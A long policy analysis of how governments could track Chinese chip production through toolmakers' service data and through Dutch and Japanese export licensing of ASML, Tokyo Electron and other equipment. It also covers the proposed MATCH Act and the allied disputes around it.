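An engineer who repairs a scanner learns its location, its model, and whether it is running. The machine's logs typically record how many wafers it has exposed, how well the layers lined up, and which parts are wearing out. With the customer's permission, the manufacturer may be able to read some of this data from another country. McGuire says that when the United States restricted servicing, American toolmakers ended both on-site and virtual support at advanced Chinese factories, so at least some toolmakers had been providing support remotely.

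ASML may know more than the logs contain. Shen told TMTPost that ASML helps customers improve their production process as well as doing repairs. An engineer giving that help to a factory that used repeated patterning would find it hard not to notice the technique. The engineer might still not know whether the chips were for phones or AI servers, since both can use the same process, or how many of the chips worked.

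No government has said publicly that it uses toolmakers' service data to monitor chip production, and the Select Committee's recommendations suggest that no general system for this exists. The committee wants BIS to make toolmakers inspect factories routinely, to check that the factories use their machines only for unrestricted chips. It also wants BIS to require notification of exports and location tracking on suitable machines, with toolmakers reporting locations when they suspect a violation. The committee would model the notifications on those BIS already requires under one licence exception for certain factories.

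Governments get some information from the manufacturers in other ways. All five toolmakers gave the committee sales data for 2022 to 2024, including their top 30 Chinese customers. BIS also learned from licence applications that ASML wanted to supply factories run by SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for US licences that named both companies and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries as end users. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw.

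Regular sharing of service data would be more difficult. Contracts usually protect a customer's production data, and China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. A Chinese factory that expected its data to reach the US government could also cut the remote connection and restrict what visiting engineers see. A narrower arrangement might still work if ASML told the Dutch government only that a machine had moved or that a customer had refused a service visit.

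American toolmakers can't provide even that much information about the factories they no longer service, but ASML still can. According to TrendForce, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed on an earnings call that the company had staff inside Chinese customers' factories. McGuire says that allied engineers work at SMIC and Huawei sites.

### What would happen without ASML's engineers

The proposed MATCH Act would end the servicing of ASML machines already installed in China. IO+ writes that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but it doesn't name a source. TrendForce's summary of the CNAS report, citing unnamed sources, says that losing routine maintenance would sharply degrade China's immersion machines within a year. It also says that ASML typically needs to service its tools about every six months.

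McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML. He wants the United States to restrict allied servicing, so he has a reason to emphasise the effect, but the claim is credible because repeated patterning requires precise alignment. A scanner that drifts out of alignment by a nanometre can still print 28-nanometre chips but is useless for the finest layers of an AI processor.

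The nearest thing to a test of withholding maintenance came after October 2022, when the United States stopped American companies from servicing tools at advanced Chinese factories. In the spring of 2025, SMIC expected quarterly revenue to fall by as much as 6 per cent, or about $135 million, after an incident during annual maintenance and problems with new equipment, according to Notebookcheck's *SMIC faces yield issues as U.S. sanctions limit tool servicing*. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* links the trouble to SMIC's engineers having to do work they weren't formally qualified for. It also mentions another possible cause, that suppliers had rushed deliveries and skipped the usual tests.

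Two and a half years without American service had hurt SMIC, but it was still producing chips and its revenue had risen slightly in the previous quarter. That is evidence against a general collapse within 18 months. It is weaker evidence about scanners, because they are harder to repair than most other tools and ASML was still allowed to service them. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company couldn't use American parts on "a limited number of systems" but could service everything else it had sold.

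Critics of a ban reply that Chinese companies would take apart, modify and copy the machines they have. Some evidence supports each part of this claim. The independent engineers show that China has people who can work on scanners without ASML. Chinese factories could also stockpile parts or strip spare machines, and IO+ reports that two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion. But stripping a spare machine helps only if its parts are in good condition, and the same parts tend to wear out in every machine. TrendForce adds that outside repairers may struggle to replace precision components, proprietary software and process settings.

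China's effort to copy foreign lithography tools is going more slowly. A state-backed manufacturer in Shanghai planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). China bought 90 from ASML in 2024. Reuters identified the manufacturer as Aishengna and quoted a source saying its machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at UBS expect high-volume production in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Chinese factories would therefore depend almost entirely on repairs for the first 18 months of a ban.

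The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Scanners could well lose accuracy within a year or so of a servicing ban while China kept making AI chips, because SMIC could move its best machines and parts from 28-nanometre production to its advanced lines. A ban might then reduce the supply of car chips before that of AI chips. How long SMIC could protect AI chip production this way depends on how many of the 300 or so immersion machines the advanced lines need and how many spare parts are in Chinese warehouses, and nobody has published either number. A servicing ban would also remove ASML's engineers, who are probably the outsiders best placed to find out.

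## Dutch licensing of ASML's machines

ASML needs a Dutch licence for the immersion scanners it sells to China, so the Dutch government holds the most complete official records on those machines. The US government can see those records only if the Dutch share them.

### Who decides, and what ASML declares

Annex I of EU Regulation 2021/821 is a common list of dual-use goods that need a licence to leave the European Union. Member states decide on the applications. Article 9 also lets a member state require licences for goods not on the list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking tools in June 2023 through an order published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023).

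The order names no country, and *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) calls it "country-neutral". ASML therefore needs a licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan as well as to China. It doesn't need one for another EU country, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023).

Customs receives the application, and the minister for foreign trade, at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, decides. The application form is the *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* from the tax authority (Belastingdienst). The exporter lists the model and version, quantity, value, recipient, end user and final destination. The exporter also attaches the contract and usually an end-user statement, which a public authority or authorised body, often a chamber of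 commerce, must legalise. An exporter can also file a trial application without these documents, so the ministry may learn of a possible sale before anyone signs a contract.

The weak point is the information on end use. Under the instructions, applicants should be as specific as possible, for example by writing "production equipment for semiconductors" instead of "semiconductor industry". A factory that makes car chips and one that makes AI processors could both truthfully give that answer. Customs can ask for technical specifications and other documents, but the standard form doesn't require the exporter to say which chips the machine will print.

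The minister can attach conditions to a licence, mainly to make sure that a machine reaches the declared site and that the buyer uses it as declared. The minister can withdraw a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy.

The government expected 24 licence applications when the 2023 order took effect, about 20 a year after that, and another five a year from an extension in 2024. ASML sold 125 immersion scanners worldwide in 2023, so one licence must often cover several machines. The form allows for this with a "global" licence, which can cover several types of goods and several destinations. The number of licences is therefore a poor guide to the number of machines, and a count would need the quantities on the licences.

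Members of parliament see much less than the ministry does. They can read the orders in the gazette and the government's policy letters, and put written questions to the minister, who publishes the answers. In July 2026 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, answered questions about ASML but declined to discuss publicly the government's contacts with individual companies or other countries (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). His answers that year explain the policy at length but give no figure for licences granted to Chinese factories.

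### What needs a licence

The Dutch restricted EUV machines first. In 2019 the government let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse. According to IO+, the government blocked ASML's first such sale at the last minute, under heavy US pressure.

The 2023 order extended the licence requirement to scanners with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less and an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Van Gerven reports in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that ASML confirmed this meant the NXT:2000i and later models. Four months later, a BIS rule also restricted the less precise NXT:1970i and 1980i at certain advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Reuters reported, in an article carried by tportal as *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, that ASML then had trouble getting licences from both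 governments and that Dutch MPs asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty.

In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of ASML's 1970i and 1980i scanners. A new order, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), extended the licence requirement to scanners with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, which covers both models. Reinette Klever, the minister at the time, said that technological developments had increased the security risks of exporting them. ASML expected no change to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*. Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry was "dissatisfied" and accused the United States of coercing its allies.

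The transfer probably improved the official record of sales, because the Dutch requirement covers every customer outside the EU, not only advanced factories. The Dutch government therefore began to receive information about 1980i sales to ordinary Chinese factories, which are the ones that might later switch to making AI chips.

| In force | What changed | Notice after publication |
|---|---|---|
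| 1 September 2023 | Licence for the NXT:2000i and later, some deposition tools, and the protective films for EUV masks | Two months |
| 7 September 2024 | Licence for the NXT:1970i and 1980i | One day |
| 1 April 2025 | Licence for some inspection, measuring and cleaning tools, more deposition tools, scanner speed upgrades and mask-design software | Eleven weeks |
| 15 November 2025 | NXT:2000i and later move to the EU's common list | None (backdated nine days) |

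One of the April 2025 additions, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), requires ASML to get a licence for equipment that makes a controlled scanner process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour. This requirement is especially useful for estimating production. Repeated patterning uses a lot of scanner time, so an application for such an upgrade may show the ministry which factories don't have enough.

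The European Commission had added many of the goods on the Dutch list to Annex I, so in November 2025 Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed them from the national list. This changed little for ASML, because customs converted its existing licences automatically. But the Dutch order had applied only to exports from the Netherlands, so the EU listing means that a chipmaker in Germany or Ireland now also needs a licence to sell a used NXT:2000i to China. The 1980i is still only on the Dutch list, so a company in another EU country could export a used one without a licence unless that country requires one.

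### Buying before the deadline

The Dutch government set out its policy in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, almost six months before the licence requirement began, so Chinese chipmakers had plenty of warning. In the third quarter, which included the start date, China's share of ASML's sales jumped to 46 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some of those machines must have been ordered long before March, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers were rushing to beat the deadline.

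In January 2024 ASML told investors that it didn't expect to get licences to ship the NXT:2000 series to China that year. It thought the restrictions would cost it 10 to 15 per cent of its equipment sales there, Mint reports. The House Select Committee's order figures show that Chinese buyers turned that year to the 1980i, the best model the Dutch order didn't cover.

The 1980i became subject to a Dutch licence the day after the government published the 2024 order, which left no time for a last-minute rush. But short notice makes little difference if the government approves the sales. The government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stated that the measure was not an export ban, and deliveries continued. IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion.

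### China's share of ASML's sales

Press reports differ on China's share of ASML's business in 2025. IO+ puts it at 33 per cent of the company's €32.7 billion revenue, while *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts it at 29.1 per cent of net sales.

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* explains the difference. Of the €32.7 billion in total revenue, €24.5 billion came from selling machines and €8.2 billion from service and upgrades. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* makes clear that the 33 per cent is China's share of machine sales alone, which comes to about €8.1 billion. The 29.1 per cent is China's share of total revenue, or about €9.5 billion. Applying 33 per cent to total revenue gives €10.8 billion, which is €1.3 billion too high. A Dutch MP made this mistake in a written question in April 2026, and the minister's reply didn't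 correct it (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

| | China's share of machine sales | China's share of total sales | Total sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | about 20% | about €9 billion |

The amounts in euros are calculated from the shares. Caixin Global gives 29 per cent for 2023, 36 for 2024 and 33 for 2025, but its 2024 figure is a share of total sales and its 2025 figure is a share of machine sales. This makes the fall in 2025 look like three percentage points when it was seven or eight. The 2023 figure could be a share of either.

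The 2026 forecast has the same problem. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) gives the 20 per cent as a share of total sales, but Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) gives it as a share of machine sales. If it is a share of total sales, China will spend only about 6 per cent less than in 2025, and its share is falling mainly because ASML is selling much more elsewhere. ASML (2026) expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, up more than a third from 2025.

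The latest quarterly figures also suggest that deliveries have held up. China accounted for 23 per cent of machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about €1.9 billion, compared with an average of €2 billion a quarter in 2025. ASML's forecasts for China have been too low before. In July 2025 it expected China's share for that year to be around 25 per cent, but its Chinese DUV business was stronger than anticipated, according to its annual report.

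### The argument over the MATCH Act

By autumn 2026 the Dutch government was trying to stop the MATCH Act, which would let Washington impose its own restrictions if allies didn't match them within 150 days. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure the Act "will not be passed". Sjoerdsma told parliament the same week that if Congress did pass it, the Netherlands would ask the US administration "to not enforce it" (Bakolia (2026), in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*).

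The Dutch mainly object to US law applying to exports from the Netherlands. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government shares its partners' general security concerns, but that every country is responsible for its own export controls. US officials reply that independent decisions by allies can defeat American ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that other countries must not undermine US controls by "backfilling", or selling what American companies no longer can (van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). His concern is justified for servicing, since ASML's engineers stayed in advanced Chinese factories after the Americans left.

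Some European critics think the Dutch government gave up its independence years ago. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi, attributes the 2023 decision to US pressure, which extended to American support for Ukraine. It adds that the larger EU countries offered little help because they were more worried about their car industries. IO+ reports a similar complaint that the Dutch government has let the US push it around even though ASML gives Europe its strongest leverage.

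The government also objects that the Act would restrict whole countries, with a presumption of denial, whereas EU policy requires officials to judge each application on its merits. The difference has little practical effect for the best immersion machines, because ASML already expected no licences for China in 2024. It matters much more for the 1980i and for servicing, where the Dutch still allow business that Congress wants to end.

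Nicole Maes, an MP from the conservative VVD party, objected to the economic cost, calling the Act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+. Judging by the 2025 figures, ASML earned about €1.4 billion from service and upgrades in China, or 4 per cent of its revenue, so Dassen's estimate must include lost machine sales. Some of those losses might be temporary. ASML says it won't be able to meet all its customers' demand in 2027 and 2028, so other buyers could take at least some of the machines no longer sold to China.

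ASML and the Dutch government also argue that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of its own lithography machines. But on an earnings call in October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low". Losing access to ASML's tools would give China much more motivation, he said, but it would still have "a very, very long way to go". His remarks are consistent with the Dutch argument but make the danger sound distant. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the Act, answers that China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market anyway. China is already trying to replace these machines, so the disagreement is about how much a ban would add to that effort.

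Critics of the US government also point out that it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds while asking ASML to give up sales. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis from the Netherlands and Bernd Lange from Germany, argue that such selective enforcement could erode European trust. Their complaint would be much weaker if Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act in the same defence bill.

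The Dutch response may go beyond lobbying. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) noted that EU law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he declined to speculate about using any of them. By late November he was saying the Netherlands and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were necessary.

### What The Hague knows, and what reaches Washington

The ministry's licence files show the model, price and declared factory of the controlled scanners ASML has been allowed to send to China since each requirement began. The ministry has less information about machines delivered earlier. Of the roughly 180 immersion scanners China bought between 2021 and 2024, only about 30 arrived after the 1980i came under Dutch control, assuming 2024's deliveries were spread evenly over the year. Most of the other 150 would have needed no Dutch licence. The exceptions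 would be any NXT:2000-series machines delivered in the last months of 2023.

Licences for spare parts may fill some of the gap. The Dutch orders also cover specially designed components for the listed machines, and the software and technology needed to use them. A licence to send parts to a particular factory is evidence that the factory has a scanner and is trying to keep it running. But if the licence names ASML's Chinese repair centre or one of its warehouses there as the destination, the ministry may not learn which factory received the part.

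The orders don't set up inspections in Chinese factories. The minister could make access or regular reports a condition of a licence, but the government hasn't said whether it does. Without such conditions, the licence files show where a machine was supposed to go but not what it is printing now.

Another limit of Dutch licensing became apparent in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that US officials had told ASML they were concerned that China might have an EUV machine. ASML denied having shipped one. Dutch files can show whether ASML ever received a licence to send one to China, but a machine first sold to a customer in another country could be sent on to China without passing through Dutch customs again. ASML's service records for its EUV machines would be better evidence, because an owner would have trouble explaining a missing machine to ASML's engineers.

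Sjoerdsma declined to say whether Washington had shared any evidence. He told parliament in July that the Dutch authorities had no grounds for enforcement action at that point. He also said that the Netherlands regularly exchanges information on export controls with partners, including the United States. He didn't disclose what the Netherlands passes on, which could range from general warnings to complete lists of machines and buyers.

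The US government probably depends on this exchange more than it did before September 2024. When BIS was licensing the 1980i for advanced Chinese factories, it received some applications directly from ASML, but those applications now go to the Dutch government. The US government can still ask ASML directly, as the House Select Committee did.

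## Japanese controls and the other suppliers

A Chinese factory that uses an ASML scanner probably coats its wafers in a Japanese machine, with Japanese chemicals. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) licenses some of these exports, so it holds records on Chinese chip factories independently of ASML and the Dutch government.

### What Japan supplies

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, dominates the market for coater-developers, the machines that spread photoresist on a wafer and later wash part of it away. By its own figures, it has held about 90 per cent of that market in recent years, and it supplies practically all of the coater-developers used with EUV scanners. Factories usually connect one coater-developer to each advanced scanner, so the number a factory buys is a rough check on how many scanners it has.

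Tokyo Electron also sells etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Screen Holdings specialises in cleaning, and Kokusai Electric in furnaces that deposit films on many wafers at once. Lasertec is the only commercial supplier of machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light.

ASML has about 83 per cent of the lithography market, and Nikon, Canon and others share the rest. Nikon makes immersion scanners, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* mentions its NSR-S631E alongside ASML's machines in an account of SMIC's 7-nanometre production. An inventory of ASML's scanners alone could therefore miss some of China's capacity. Canon sells older types of scanner, as well as nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into the resist like a stamp.

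Japanese companies also make most of the world's advanced photoresist. It expires within months, so a factory can't stockpile it for years as it can a scanner, and regular purchases are a sign that a production line is running.

The hardest Japanese products to replace are the coater-developers and mask inspection machines for EUV, but these are of little use to China without an EUV scanner. For Chinese factories that use immersion scanners, advanced photoresist and the matching coater-developers are probably the bigger problem. American and Chinese companies offer alternatives to many Japanese etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

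### The 23 tool types

Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, exporters need METI's permission to send listed goods abroad (Article 48) or to provide listed technology (Article 25). In 2023 METI added 23 types of chipmaking tool to the list. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) breaks them down into 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rule also covers software designed for using the tools, and the technology needed to design or make them.

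The controls affected about 10 Japanese companies. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister at the time, said the controls applied to all regions and weren't aimed at any one country, according to Taipei Times (2023). However, exporters need an individual licence for China but can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

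According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, METI normally screens each transaction, but a company with a well-established internal control system can apply for a bulk licence that covers many transactions. METI therefore screens the sale of a deposition machine to Shanghai before the machine ships, while one bound for Taiwan may ship under a bulk licence. If the Taiwanese buyer later resells the machine, METI may have to get the details from the exporter's files.

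METI has changed the rules several times since.

| In force | What changed |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2024 | Revised limits for some of the 23 tool types; new controls on technology for the latest transistor design and on microscopes for copying chip layouts |
| 28 May 2025 | Advanced chips and computers containing them; scanner upgrades, nanoimprint machines, and more etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools |
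| 9 October 2025 | Wider catch-all rule for goods that aren't on the list |
| 14 February 2026 | Three new types of goods, none of them a chipmaking tool |

One of the 2024 changes narrowed the controls. Until then, Japan required a licence for any immersion scanner with a calculated resolution of 45 nanometres or less. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) added a second test, so a scanner now needs a licence only if its overlay error is also 2.4 nanometres or less. The change took effect the day after the Dutch widened their rule to the same 2.4-nanometre limit. METI's stated aim was a level playing field, but Japan no longer gets licence applications for less precise immersion scanners.

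The 2025 additions are more helpful for estimating production. METI's *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025) lists machines that measure overlay, which a factory needs for repeated patterning, and machines that etch the vertical connections through a chip, which memory makers use to stack HBM. Licence applications for these tools can therefore show which factories are preparing for such work. Japan now also requires a licence for advanced chips themselves, so a Japanese dealer who resells AI servers abroad should appear in METI's records. But the same amendment made bulk licences easier to get for certain photoresists and masks, so METI will probably receive fewer individual applications for them.

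### The end-user list and the catch-all rule

Japan's catch-all rule can require a licence for goods that aren't on the control list. The October 2025 version, set out in METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), concerns conventional weapons. For most countries, including China, it now applies to selected goods such as processors, memory chips, oscilloscopes and lathes. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods will be used to develop, make or use weapons, or that the buyer does or has done such work.

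"Knows" has a narrower meaning in Japan's export controls than in US law. A Japanese exporter is considered to know something if it appears in the contract or other relevant documents, or if the buyer or its agent has said so. An American exporter can also be liable for ignoring a high probability that something is true.

Japan also treats an exporter as knowing about a buyer's weapons work if the buyer is listed under conventional weapons on METI's Foreign End User List. The exporter can still sell without a licence if the goods are clearly for another purpose, and METI gives 20 points to check. One warning sign is an order that makes no sense for the buyer, such as a small bakery buying several high-performance lasers. Others include a freight company as the final user and an unusually large order for spare parts.

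The rule's main weakness for monitoring chip factories is that it leaves out customs heading 8486, which covers chipmaking machines. If a Chinese factory orders an unlisted cleaning machine, the exporter usually doesn't have to apply for a license under this rule unless METI tells it to. The test is also about weapons, so the rule wouldn't cover a factory just because it makes AI chips.

The reform also lets METI stop some indirect sales. Russia had been getting Japanese parts for its weapons, reportedly in part through countries that Japan trusts. METI can now order an exporter to apply for a licence when goods bound for one of these 27 "Group A" countries, which include Germany and South Korea, might be sent on to a country of concern. Taiwan isn't in Group A, so the ordinary catch-all tests apply to exports there, even though it qualifies for the simpler procedure for listed chipmaking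 tools.

### How Japan differs from the United States

The US Entity List names SMIC, Huawei and YMTC. Japan's list concerns weapons, and its chipmaking rules specify machines rather than companies. METI can consider who the buyer is when deciding on an application, but it doesn't require a licence for every export to SMIC just because SMIC is the buyer.

The Japanese tool rules apply when a machine or its technology leaves Japan. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made tools, but since December 2024 BIS has exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of its requirements for them (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is the MATCH Act?*). BIS's reason was that these governments can control the tools themselves. In practice, a tool shipped from Japan can reach a Chinese factory that couldn't get the same tool from the United States.

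The third difference is that Tokyo Electron, unlike its American competitors, can still service machines at advanced Chinese factories, including models it might no longer be allowed to sell, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Besides the listed tools themselves, Japan's 2023 rule covers only the software for using them and the technology for designing or making them, so an engineer's knowledge of how to repair one seems to be mostly outside it. Tokyo Electron's engineers, like ASML's, can see which machines are running.

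BIS can send an officer to the buyer after delivery. Under the Act, METI inspects exporters in Japan, and it has been focusing these inspections based on each company's internal controls and sensitive technology. The inspections can show what a company shipped and what the buyer promised, but not whether the machine is still at the buyer's site.

A method Japan already uses to track other industrial machines could help monitor chipmaking tools. METI allows bulk licences for machine tools going to certain countries if the tools contain a relocation detector, which disables the machine when someone moves it. METI's chipmaking amendments don't require these detectors. A similar device on an etching machine would reveal that someone had moved it to another factory.

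### Buying the same tool from California and Tokyo

SMIC might want a machine designed to fill the tiny holes above transistors with tungsten from the bottom up, which avoids leaving gaps. The American and Japanese control lists both cover such machines, and Applied Materials in California and Tokyo Electron both sell tungsten deposition equipment.

If the machine is for SMIC's 7-nanometre production, Applied Materials needs a US licence because of the tool, the buyer and the factory. BIS starts from a presumption of denial and would almost certainly refuse.

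Tokyo Electron also needs a licence, but METI doesn't have to start from a presumption of denial. If it accepted SMIC's statement that the factory makes phone chips, it could approve the sale, perhaps with conditions. The US exclusion for Japan would normally leave that decision to METI, unless the machine exceeded the 25 per cent limit on controlled American parts. METI doesn't publish its decisions on individual sales, so outsiders can't tell how often it approves such sales.

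Japan can know more than the US about SMIC's equipment because its licensing is more permissive. If METI approves an export, it has a record of the machine and the factory it went to. BIS has only a refused application, or no record at all if Applied Materials expected a refusal and never applied.

An ordinary cleaning machine that is on neither the US nor the Japanese list of the most advanced tools may still need a US licence if it is going to SMIC's advanced factory. The same kind of machine shipped from Japan may need no Japanese licence, and METI may never hear of the sale.

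### Sales to China and pressure from Washington

Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai sold 1.47 trillion yen ($9.19 billion) of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*. That is slightly less than ASML alone sold there in 2025. The article's headline puts the fall in sales at 10 per cent, but its text also gives 12 per cent, as does Wang (2026) in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*.

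Sales by Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, the three companies that mainly make tools for forming circuits on wafers, fell by almost 20 per cent. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from 50 per cent in April–June 2024 to 27 per cent in January–March 2026.

Nikkei attributed the decline to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an analyst who blamed Japan's controls for speeding this up. Some of the fall could be a return to normal after heavy buying in 2023 and 2024. If Chinese machines are replacing Japanese ones, METI's files will cover a shrinking share of each factory's equipment, and a drop in Japanese sales won't mean China is adding less capacity.

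In July 2024, the US government threatened to apply its foreign direct product rule to companies such as Tokyo Electron if they kept supplying China. *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Tokyo Electron's shares fell by nearly 7.5 per cent. The United States then exempted Japan, but the MATCH Act could end that exemption.

Hamamoto says that the Japanese government presents its controls as its own decision while coordinating closely with Washington in private. He runs a company that sells export-control software, and he cites no government statement from 2026 to support this. But his account fits what happened in 2023, when, after months of American lobbying, Nishimura denied that Japan was coordinating with the United States. By early October 2026, METI had added no chipmaking tools to its controls that year.

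Tokyo Electron earns 27 per cent of its revenue in China. That is a smaller share than two years ago, but a ban would still cost it a lot. In July, TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) described Japanese and Dutch toolmakers as reassessing their exposure to China.

### Chinese pressure on Japan

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list, which cuts them off from Chinese dual-use goods, and another 20 on a watch list, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026).

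Export controls on materials can also affect toolmakers. Etching machines, for example, have parts coated with yttrium oxide to withstand the plasma inside, and China has required licences for yttrium exports since April 2025. A Japanese buyer may have to explain what the material is for. This gives Beijing information about Japan's supply chain, much as METI's licences give Tokyo information about China's.

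China can also make it harder for Japanese companies to sell there. In September 2026 it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 per cent from importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on chips. China calls the deposits a provisional anti-dumping measure. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has urged China to withdraw its separate controls on dual-use exports, which he said run counter to international trade practice (Jiji Press, *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*). The prospect of more measures like these gives Japan a reason to be cautious about tightening its own controls.

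### Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

German companies supply parts that ASML can't easily replace. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners, and Trumpf makes the lasers that power the EUV light sources. The German export office, BAFA, licenses exports under the same EU control list as the Dutch government. But parts sent to ASML in the Netherlands normally need no licence because they stay inside the EU, so Zeiss's delivery records would be a better guide to ASML's output than BAFA's files.

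South Korea matters for HBM because it has SK Hynix and Samsung, as well as Hanmi Semiconductor, which makes machines that bond memory chips into stacks. The government controls listed dual-use goods and separately reviews exports of "national core technology", which includes advanced memory processes. SK Hynix and Samsung also run large memory factories in China. BIS ended their exemption and has since received licence applications for American tools bound for those factories.

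Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, requires licences for listed strategic goods. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need permission to sell them controlled goods. But the list wouldn't have covered Huawei's alleged front companies.

BIS excluded 33 countries in December 2024, including Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. A tool shipped to China from a Korean or Taiwanese factory can therefore need a US licence when a similar tool shipped from Japan doesn't.

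## Getting allied rules to match

A chip factory needs every type of tool on its production line but only one supplier for each, so an export control on a tool does little unless every country that makes the tool applies it. Suppose a Chinese memory maker wants 20 etching machines, 12 from Lam Research in California and eight from Tokyo Electron. If BIS refuses to license the 12 and Japan lets Tokyo Electron supply all 20, the factory opens a few months late with the same capacity. Lam loses 12 sales, and the official record of the machines is in Tokyo instead of Washington.

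The number of governments that must agree depends on the tool. For immersion scanners it is mainly two, because ASML and Nikon are the only established suppliers outside China. Etching and deposition tools are harder to control because China has competitive suppliers of its own, so its chipmakers could still buy tools at home even if the allies agreed. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

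### What Washington can do about a gap

The first option is to negotiate. American officials can show an ally intelligence about a Chinese factory, or offer something in return for a new rule, usually an exemption. If a country adopts equivalent rules, its companies need a licence from their own government but not from BIS.

BIS can also restrict people. Since October 2022, "US persons", who include American citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if nothing they handle is American. That month, ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. A year later, BIS exempted people who work for companies based in allied countries. Ending this exemption would have a limited effect on servicing, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, as ChinaTalk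 points out.

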